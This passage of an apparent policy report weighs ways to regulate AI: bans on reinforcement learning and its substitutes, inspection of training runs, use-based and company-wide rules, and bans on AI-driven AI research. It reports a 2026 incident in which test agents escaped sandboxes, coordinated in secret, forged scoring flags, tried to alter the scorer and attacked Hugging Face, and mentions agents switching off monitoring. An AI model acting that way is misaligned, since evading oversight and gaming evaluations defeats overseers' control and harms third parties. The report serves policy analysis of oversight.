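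The last substitute is to cut the long task into short ones. The developer uses RL only on tasks of 100 steps, and software then chains them together, passing notes from each piece of work to the next. Short-task training can bring large gains on long tasks. If a job needs 100 pieces in a row and the model gets each right with probability 0.99, it finishes the job 37% of the time. If training raises that to 0.999, it finishes 90% of the time. (This assumes that one error ruins the job and that errors are independent, which is too pessimistic for a model that can notice its mistakes.)

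Supporters of the ban might be content with that outcome. Cohen's argument concerns agents that accept a cost now for a larger reward much later, and a reward after every 100 steps gives a model less reason to do so. But it depends on how the developer scores each piece. Suppose a second model estimates V, the chance that the whole job will eventually succeed, and the reward for each piece is the change in V. Over the whole job these rewards add up to

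(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (R − V_last) = R − V₀,

which is the final outcome minus a constant. If the estimates are good, a model that cares only about the next 100 steps will choose what a far-sighted one would choose. On paper every task is short.

Three possible wordings of the ban fare as follows.

| Substitute | Ban on "reinforcement learning" on long tasks | Ban on changing a model's parameters according to scores on long tasks | Ban on any process that improves performance on long tasks |
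|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes | Disputable | Covered | Covered |
| Distillation from somebody else's RL-trained model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Evolutionary search on parameters | Disputable | Covered | Covered |
| Evolving instructions and software | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Chaining short tasks | Not covered | Not covered, or disputable if the scores estimate long-run success | Covered |
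| Harmless work that the ban also stops | Robots and other machines that learn long routines | The same, and fine-tuning on a customer's completed jobs | Pretraining on better text, and fixing ordinary bugs |

The middle wording looks best to me of the three kinds of drafting one could attempt

A legal definition that covers generating attempts, scoring them and using the scores to change the model describes acts that leave records. It still doesn't cover distillation or most chaining of short tasks.

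### Bright lines and broad words

Hernández argues that rules should be precise. Nuclear agreements, she points out, use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, rather than banning "whatever weapons might end humanity". If a rule is vague, company lawyers identify the grey areas and advise on how to work in them. She compares this to multinationals that avoid tax up to the legal limit and achieve perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent.

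Her examples are all physical quantities, though, and the amount of plutonium someone holds doesn't depend on how they describe it. The algebra above shows that the same change to a model can count as RL or supervised learning depending on how an engineer describes it. Hernández herself wants the bright lines drawn around dangerous capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help. She expects policymakers left to themselves to fall back on compute limits.

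A precise definition also fails when the features it lists do not match what makes something dangerous. The US federal ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, named models, listed physical features and capped new magazines at ten rounds. Semi-automatic hunting rifles that fire more powerful cartridges stayed legal. A ban on one named RL algorithm would have the same defect.

A broad standard closes those gaps but makes the law less certain. Read literally, a ban on any process that improves performance on long tasks would forbid a programmer from fixing a crash that stopped an agent halfway through its work. No regulator would prosecute that, but the law would then depend in practice on what the regulator chose to prosecute, and a developer would learn whether a method was allowed only after paying for the training. Large companies can pay lawyers to estimate the risk, while university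 groups and small firms are more likely to avoid any method that might be illegal.

A legislature could list known methods, add a general clause for methods with the same effect, and let developers ask for a binding ruling before they train. Developers could then settle the uncertainty earlier, when doing so costs less. The regulator would need engineers who can answer within weeks, and developers would have to reveal plans they regard as their most valuable secrets.

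Penalties also affect the choice, because even a perfectly worded law achieves little if companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, as Hernández warns they do. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amended Act lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

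### What an inspector could see

The most direct check is to repeat part of the training. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out a scheme for large training runs that works roughly like this:

1. The developer keeps a record of each run: the code, the data and their order, the random seeds, and regular snapshots of the model's parameters.
2. From time to time, the chips themselves store a short fingerprint of the parameters they are working on.
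3. Inspectors pick some chips and ask for the training record that explains each fingerprint.
4. They rerun a few stretches of that record, to check that the stated code and data really lead from one snapshot to the next.

Inspectors don't need to repeat the whole training run. If a developer has forged 5% of the stretches, inspectors who check 60 at random have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one forgery. They can use the fingerprints to detect a run that the developer never declared, provided they know where the chips are.

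Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because chips round numbers, and the result of a long sum depends on the order in which they add its terms. Two honest runs of the same program can therefore diverge. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed how to record the rounding decisions so that a second machine reproduces training exactly, on models of up to 117 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud had found a check that needs less computation. A model temporarily fits the data it was just trained on unusually well, so an inspector can test whether a snapshot shows this effect on the data that the record lists.

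RL complicates inspection further because the record has to include every attempt, the state of the simulated computer or website that the model worked on, and the version of the program that graded it. A live website will have changed by the time an inspector arrives, but the inspector can still check the update without repeating the attempt, by taking the recorded text and score as given. The published methods for doing this are still closer to laboratory demonstrations than to an inspection routine for frontier RL.

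Even a perfect rerun of the training would not show whether fine-tuning on successes broke a rule. It would confirm only that the developer trained the model on 100,000 transcripts by supervised learning. To detect a violation, a regulator would also need to know where the transcripts came from and why somebody kept those and discarded others. A rule would have to require developers to record where their training text came from and how it was selected, including text they buy from other companies.

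Patterns of computation can give outsiders evidence of which training technique a developer is using. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in lockstep on text that already exists. In RL, the model has to generate its attempts first, often on separate chips, and the attempts finish at different times. The share of operations spent on generation also differs. In ordinary pretraining it is zero. In RL, with N parameters and eight attempts of T tokens each, generation takes 2N × 8T = 16NT operations. Updating the model on all eight takes another 6N × 8T = 48NT, so generation is 25% of the total. If two attempts succeed and the developer fine-tunes on those alone, the update takes only 12NT and generation rises to 57% of the total.

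An inspector who can measure what the chips are doing has a fair chance of telling pretraining from RL, if the developer is not trying to hide anything. Telling RL from ordinary use is harder, because a company that serves customers also generates text. It could save the successful jobs, score them later and fine-tune on them a month afterwards in another building. Evolutionary search would look even more like ordinary use, because it never runs the backward pass that marks training. For the same reason, it could in principle run on chips built only for inference, which some proposals would permit because such chips cannot train models efficiently.

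Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated how ready such monitoring tools were in July 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means real-world use needs significant effort, and "low" means not even a working prototype exists. Data-centre monitoring rates high, but that category also includes switching chips off and limiting the connections between them, so the rating does not mean that anyone can reliably recognise reinforcement learning from outside. Monitoring through features built into the chips and monitoring by software both rate low, and Barnett and colleagues think the software may be easier to subvert.

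Methods that rely on people score higher in these ratings than automated ones. Protected channels for whistleblowers rate high, while auditors who work inside the company and inspections of its safety and security practices rate medium. Automated auditors, AI systems that would watch for prohibited work without exposing a company's secrets, rate low. The ratings cover only the technology, not whether an engineer with valuable shares in the company will report the company or whether an inspector will understand the answers.

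Staff are probably the best source available in 2026 for detecting violations of a ban on a training method. Many people know how a large model was made, including the engineers who build the practice tasks and the graders. But they can report a violation only if they recognise one. An engineer who fine-tunes a model on its own successful attempts may honestly say that the company does no reinforcement learning. The same engineer could give an inspector a useful answer if asked who or what decided which attempts went into the training set.

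## What changes if the law regulates what people do with AI?

An inspector enforcing a rule on an activity, such as screening job applicants with AI or releasing a model, does not have to work out whether the developer used reinforcement learning. Legislators first applied these rules to the use of finished systems, and more recently also to what developers do before anyone outside the company can use a model.

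### Europe's list of uses

The EU AI Act regulates uses mainly through two lists. Article 5 bans practices such as social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness and assessing asylum claims. A company that sells a system for a high-risk use must manage its risks, check its data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it.

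Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the change took effect on July 27, 2026, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes this law as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, as does Danish Standards in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

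| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

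According to Danish Standards, lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. The required level of accuracy has to be set separately for hiring software, credit scoring and border control. As a result, a law adopted in June 2024 will not apply to its main list of risky uses until three and a half years later.

The list has held up better than the timetable. The new ban on intimate images covers every kind of image generator, including kinds not yet invented. A company could not escape a rule on hiring software by using any of the substitutes for reinforcement learning in the previous section, because the rule would apply to any model that ranks applicants, including a distilled one.

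### The American case for regulating applications

The main US argument for regulating applications is that harm depends on where and how people use a system. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare careful drivers taking large pickup trucks down a narrow street at 10 mph with teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous despite being less powerful, and the same speed limit applies to both.

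The comparison works well for everyday harms. A small model that wrongly rejects loan applications can hurt more people than a huge one that never leaves a laboratory, but a compute threshold would miss the small model. Frazier and Reddie add that bias, false statements and disinformation all arise in models far below the usual thresholds. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models. He warned in his veto message that focusing only on the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

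But traffic law covers more than speed. Manufacturers must meet brake and crash standards before they sell a car, and drivers of heavy trucks need a special licence. Frazier and Reddie also want rules that go beyond use. Developers would have to disclose where their training data came from and which uses it suits, because a model trained on records from North American hospitals may fail in a rural African clinic. Frazier and Reddie would still use computing power as a trigger for closer scrutiny of a model's data and intended uses.

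### One model, many uses

Use-based rules work best when a product has one purpose. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows that customers will use it for hiring. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether a customer will use it to draft a recipe, rank applicants or look for security flaws. Under the EU Act, a customer who uses such a system for a high-risk purpose can become subject to the seller's duties, despite knowing much less than the seller about how the model works.

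Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use a Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how far such duties can spread. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, loans or other services. It defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to post a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The employer in the paper's example is a small business, which the bill would have exempted, but the same reasoning applies to larger employers.

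They also argue that regulating use is the wrong way to deal with a model that deceives people. If a model has learned during training to mislead its users, those users are the likely victims, and most of them have no way to discover the deception.

Rules on use are even harder to enforce once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters, stored as files). Anyone can then copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and the developer cannot recall them. The law can only deter users one at a time. If a thousand people wanted to make a weapon with such a model and fear of prison stopped 99% of them, ten would still try. That level of compliance would be a great success for a hiring rule, but a rule against making weapons may fail if one person breaks it. The decision to publish is therefore the last act that a regulator can realistically control for the worst harms.

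### Rules for the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems instead of particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties it imposes mostly concern conduct, so the proposal is in substance an activity rule for a handful of large companies.

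Their argument draws on a contrast between banks and drug companies. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators approve drugs one by one. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by managing itself badly, so regulators watch the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, for several reasons:

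- Some risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.
- Models can be more dangerous together than apart. One might be a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons, while a weaker one has that knowledge.
- Developers constantly fine-tune and combine models, so a rule for each "new model" requires a definition of "new". A company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running without settling that.
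- If duties began only once a model had shown dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

The obvious way for a developer to evade a spending trigger is to divide its spending among subsidiaries. A developer spending $2.4 billion, for example, could split that among three subsidiaries so that each stays below the threshold. Courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such evasion to be easy to spot because the industry has so few large developers.

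The second objection, which they take more seriously, is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss many of the companies whose models have them. They admit they have no very good answer, but they think regulators will need to know what the largest developers are doing anyway, since new kinds of danger are likely to appear there first. They also expect a spending trigger to need updating less often than a technical one. That may be optimistic, because as spending across the industry rises, a fixed $1 billion line will cover companies well behind the leaders.

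California and New York already combine a compute threshold that identifies frontier developers with a revenue threshold that determines which of them have the main duties. A newer proposal is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes binding rules for its members under government supervision. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering one for AI. The version Lawfare describes would bind all frontier developers.

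### A break-in before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two METR staff spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

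According to KQED, OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to break in and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually stuck on one of these.

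On July 8 one of the agents began leaving messages in a store of software packages that all the sandboxes shared. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to forge the flags. They wrongly believed the scorer would also read their records to check how they had obtained each flag, so they organised large projects to trick or alter the scorer. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of one of these projects. OpenAI first said the models were looking for the answers to the test, but METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

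Supporters of a technique rule can cite this case too. It fits Cohen's prediction that capable agents will try to take over whatever process gives them reward, since these agents attacked the process that graded them. But the attack happened during an evaluation, when a high score no longer changed the model. The agents may have learned to value scores, or they may simply have learned to finish tasks by any means. The Hugging Face case does not show whether another training method would have prevented the attack.

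The attack does show that serious harm can occur before release. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that an unreleased internal model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. He also notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. OpenAI may not have known this at the time, but a duty to look for and report such behaviour might have revealed it two months before the attack.

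### Which rules applied

Rules on use barely applied to the attack because no customer was involved. Rules on the developer's conduct came closer to covering it, but most had gaps or had not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Did it apply in July 2026? |
|---|---|
| EU bans and high-risk duties | No. Hacking is on neither list, and the Act exempts testing before release |
| EU duties for developers of general-purpose models | Not for the unreleased model |
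| New York's RAISE Act | No. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| California's duty to report critical safety incidents | No, according to KQED |
| California's duty to follow a published safety framework | Yes, but only for catastrophic risks |
| US computer-crime law | Doubtful, because it punishes people who break in intentionally |
| California's law on public nuisance and deception | Yes, according to the state's lawsuit |

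California's reporting duty has the most instructive gap. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. According to KQED, this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes evaluations like OpenAI's. A lawyer could dispute that exclusion, because the law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It makes an exception for evaluations designed to produce that behaviour, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception may not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Legislators wanted to spare developers who look for bad behaviour under controlled conditions, and did not provide for tests that go beyond those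 conditions.

California sued under older law instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. He argues that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" because it knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that its safety promises were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Bonta called the Hugging Face hack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). The court has not ruled on these claims.

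An advantage of nuisance law is that nobody needs to define a training method, a model or a use, because the court decides whether the company's conduct endangered the public. But it can decide only after the fact, and until then developers have to guess what it will demand. If California wins, the judge's order would amount to an activity rule for one company. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If that is right, it is a reason to write a rule for all of them. OpenAI's own policy paper from October 2026, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls on governments to write rules of this kind, requiring developers, and those who run or use their models, to secure the systems they control.

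### A review at each step

OpenAI has changed its own rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when staff use it for their work) and external deployment. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, during the research stage models train without an internet connection, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

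The reviews would not have prevented the July attack, because the model that carried out most of it was still in a research evaluation and had no next stage to move to. The research controls address that problem more directly, provided they cover evaluations as well as training. A review before internal use instead addresses the danger from agents that a company's own staff use. According to Boone, California's complaint cites an October report by OpenAI that agents its staff were using could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Staff may also give such agents access to valuable code and let them carry out AI research, which some legislators want to restrict separately.

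In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for an even earlier check, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This combines regulation by technique with regulation by activity, since using reinforcement learning would trigger a duty to document safety. A developer could still avoid the duty by fine-tuning on successful attempts, but would have less reason to than under a ban, since it would escape only some paperwork. OpenAI describes a full "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as something to work towards.

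A company that adopts a review voluntarily can also drop it. An index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED. A binding requirement is not enough either if it is too general. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI signed an agreement with California in 2025 that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, but the requirement did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. For such reviews to work, a law would have to specify what the reviewers examine, including the sandboxes used for testing, and give them the power to stop a model from moving on.

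Outsiders would also need a way to check what happens inside the company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. METR's investigators had access because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. The agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which a regulator enforcing a rule on testing would most need to know.

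## Is a ban on AI-driven AI research a ban on a technique or an activity?

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building better AI systems, which then do the same. Several members of the US Congress want to ban it, and they could use any of the four kinds of rule. A law could treat AI-driven research as an activity or, because it is part of how developers build the next model, as a technique. It could also target a model's ability to do research or the computing power that AI agents use for it.

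Supporters of a ban fear a loop in which progress keeps getting faster. Suppose a new model takes 12 months of research, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next takes 8 months, the one after that takes a little over 5, and any number of generations would fit into 36 months. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, every one takes 12 months and new models don't arrive any faster. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think at least some speed-up is plausible, though shortages of computing power could dampen it. They also warn that governments and companies may not be able to adapt any faster than they do now.

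### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would be permanent, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Development of the most advanced systems would also pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

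A separate prohibition in the bill covers self-improvement. Del Schlangen, writing in *Reason*, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. The first covers any model able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

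The ban would prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics. It would apply to investors, and to universities that keep a downloaded copy of such a model. It would also cover internal deployment, which matters because a developer can use a model for research without ever selling it. Chan and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over "almost all their coding to AI".

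This is a capability rule. A model with the forbidden capacity would be illegal regardless of how its developer trained it, even if nobody had used it for research. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The criminal penalties would also apply to reckless violations, so a developer who knew that a model might well have one of the forbidden characteristics could not train it to find out without risking prosecution.

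Sen. Bernie Sanders's office justified the bill partly by citing the Hugging Face attack, which it said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. It also argued that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had done nothing meaningful to back up their promises to pause. Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach.

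Schlangen objects that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, without a definition. He also found that the sponsors' press release says today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would outlaw models that people already use. People could argue about whether a particular speed-up counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

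The scope of a ban on AI-driven AI research depends largely on how much of the research a model must automate to be covered. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A ban on models that automate any part of this would cover practically every good programming model, while a ban on models that automate all of it may cover none of today's models.

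The sponsors could reply that they mean to cover today's models, since they want to pause advanced development anyway. According to their summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The ability to do AI research would be much harder to remove, because a model that writes and debugs software well can also write and debug training code. Removing its ability to work on training code would probably make it worse at other software.

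### Narrower bans

In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, short for recursive self-improvement. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be an important priority for the new Congress and might win Republican support. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the broader bill, according to Reason. The narrower bill therefore still needs to define what it would ban.

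Rep. Ro Khanna has planned another bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would outlaw recursive self-improvement by AI models. It would also bar models from altering "on their own" their main goals, their containment or the controls that shut them down. Both bans would last until the government had safeguards in place and an agency gave its approval, so the law would work more like a licence requirement than a permanent ban.

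The part about shutdown controls is much easier to enforce than the part about self-improvement. A developer can list the software that stops a model, and an inspector can check who can change it, but nobody can list in advance every piece of work that might improve a model. The words "on their own" also leave room for evasion, because a company could have an engineer approve each step of a project that agents had planned and carried out.

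### Four ways to write the rule

| What triggers the ban | What a regulator would measure | Ordinary work it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a model can automate AI research | Scores on research tasks, and trials that compare AI with human researchers | Selling a good programming model to a bank |
| Activity: AI does more than a set share of the research, or acts without human approval | Researchers' time, who wrote the code, and who approved what | Fixing bugs automatically overnight |
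| Technique: a model trains its successor | Which models wrote the new model's data and training code, or graded its answers | Distillation, and using one model to grade another |
| Input: agents spend more than a set amount of computing power on research | The agents' own computation and the experiments they start | Safety tests that agents run |

The capability version depends on tests, and most existing tests cover software engineering rather than choosing what to investigate. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how well good scores predict real productivity. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Results also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford,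 who observes that AI companies can get far more out of the same model than the public can because they run it with much more computing power. A regulator with a small testing budget could therefore clear a model that does forbidden research inside the company.

A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog raised a different problem with activity rules based on AI's share of the work. AI changes which work a company does, so its share can be a poor measure of its effect on progress. Suppose a team does 100 hours of research a week, and agents add 300 hours of minor experiments that nobody would have run otherwise. AI now does 75% of the work, but if an hour of the extra work is worth a tenth as much as an hour of the team's, progress is only 30% faster. A cap on AI's share would stop this company. It would allow another where agents do 5% of the work but choose which experiments to run,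 even though those agents might influence the next model far more.

A ban on models training their successors has to define "training", because developers already use models to write practice data, grade answers and teach smaller models. If each of these uses counts, the ban covers much of ordinary post-training. If the ban applies only when a model does the whole job, developers can avoid it by having a person start the run. The ban also misses a model that suggests a better algorithm for people to use, because the model contributes only an idea, which may not appear in the training records.

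An input rule has to count the right computation. Take 10,000 agents that use the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, each writing 50 tokens a second around the clock. At 2 × 10^11 operations per token, they use

2 × 10^11 × 50 × 10^4 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10^21 operations a day.

The agents would need almost two years to use as much computing power as that model's original training run, which took 6 × 10^24 operations. A compute threshold designed for training would therefore miss them. The experiments that agents start can use far more computing power than the agents themselves, so a useful rule would have to count both. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing power that Google uses to develop its next Gemini models.

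Chips do the same kind of arithmetic whether an agent is improving a training algorithm or a payroll program. To find out what the computation was for, an inspector would have to read the agent's instructions and records. A rule limiting the computing power used for AI research therefore depends on a definition of that activity, which an ordinary limit on training compute mostly doesn't need.

All four versions would also cover safety research. Chan and colleagues count safety and security work as part of AI research, and think automation could improve oversight by giving people better tools and more time. Legislators could exempt safety research, but developers would then have a reason to label other work as safety research. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

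### How much faster is AI research going?

A ban on "greatly" accelerating research requires someone to measure the acceleration. METR tried to measure it at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

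METR's estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

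METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is m times as fast as before, and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone has made it

1 + 0.8(m − 1)

times as fast. These are the results if the 80% holds for every estimate:

| METR's analysis | Pace compared with before | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1.1 | 1.08 |
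| Including other developers' models | 1.4 | 1.32 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| Highest estimate | 2.9 | 2.52 |

If a law defined "greatly" as 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic would exceed the limit on the main estimate, but not if METR included other companies' models. A prosecutor would also have to show which model caused the speedup, because METR measured the pace of a whole company that uses several models.

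A regulator who saw only published models would have had even less evidence. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A law could give inspectors access to this material but would not settle how to interpret it, since METR found several plausible interpretations of much of what it saw.

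Anthropic has already had trouble with a similar threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further after reading the November assessment, concluding that Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's policy is voluntary, so such a disagreement leads to an argument between experts, but under the Sanders and Casar bill it could decide whether somebody goes to prison.

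Asking staff how much AI helps them is cheaper but less reliable. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's employee survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the survey answers about Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, did not clearly correspond to any particular kind of speed-up.

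Counting code can mislead as well. Kwa, a METR researcher, examined Anthropic's report that its code output had risen eightfold, and concluded, over the objections of some colleagues, that the speed-up in research could be much smaller. A simple calculation shows why. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI makes it eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, research becomes

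1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would only double in speed.

The term "recursive self-improvement" can refer to very different amounts of automation. In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called the process a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. A ban that used this definition would cover what DeepMind already does, but such assistance would remain legal if the ban covered only research that AI does without people.

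### What a person would have to approve

A rule could avoid measuring speed by requiring a named person to approve certain decisions, such as starting a large training run, giving agents more computing power, or changing the systems that monitor them. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies record how they use AI in high-stakes decisions and which permissions they give it. They think governments could collect some of this information confidentially. An approval rule like this regulates an activity, and an inspector could check compliance against records that a well-run company should keep anyway.

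A rule that required approval for every change would probably achieve less than one that required it only for a short list of important decisions. If agents produce 200 changes a day for each researcher, a researcher who spends an entire eight-hour day reviewing them has 2.4 minutes per change. People would soon approve changes they had not understood. A short list gives them time to examine the evidence, though somebody would have to update it as agents take on new kinds of work.

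This version of the rule protects human control more than it limits speed. A company could obey it and still double its pace, with people approving every large training run. That may be acceptable to legislators who mainly fear that agents will act without permission. Those who fear the pace itself would need a limit on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources behind them, because a ban on AI-driven research would still leave people free to look for better algorithms themselves.

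## What does a compute limit restrict, and how does it weaken?

A limit on computing power applies whether people or AI agents find the next improvement, so it appeals to legislators who fear the pace of AI development. But it restricts only one input to that development, and developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit weakens over time.

### The case for counting operations

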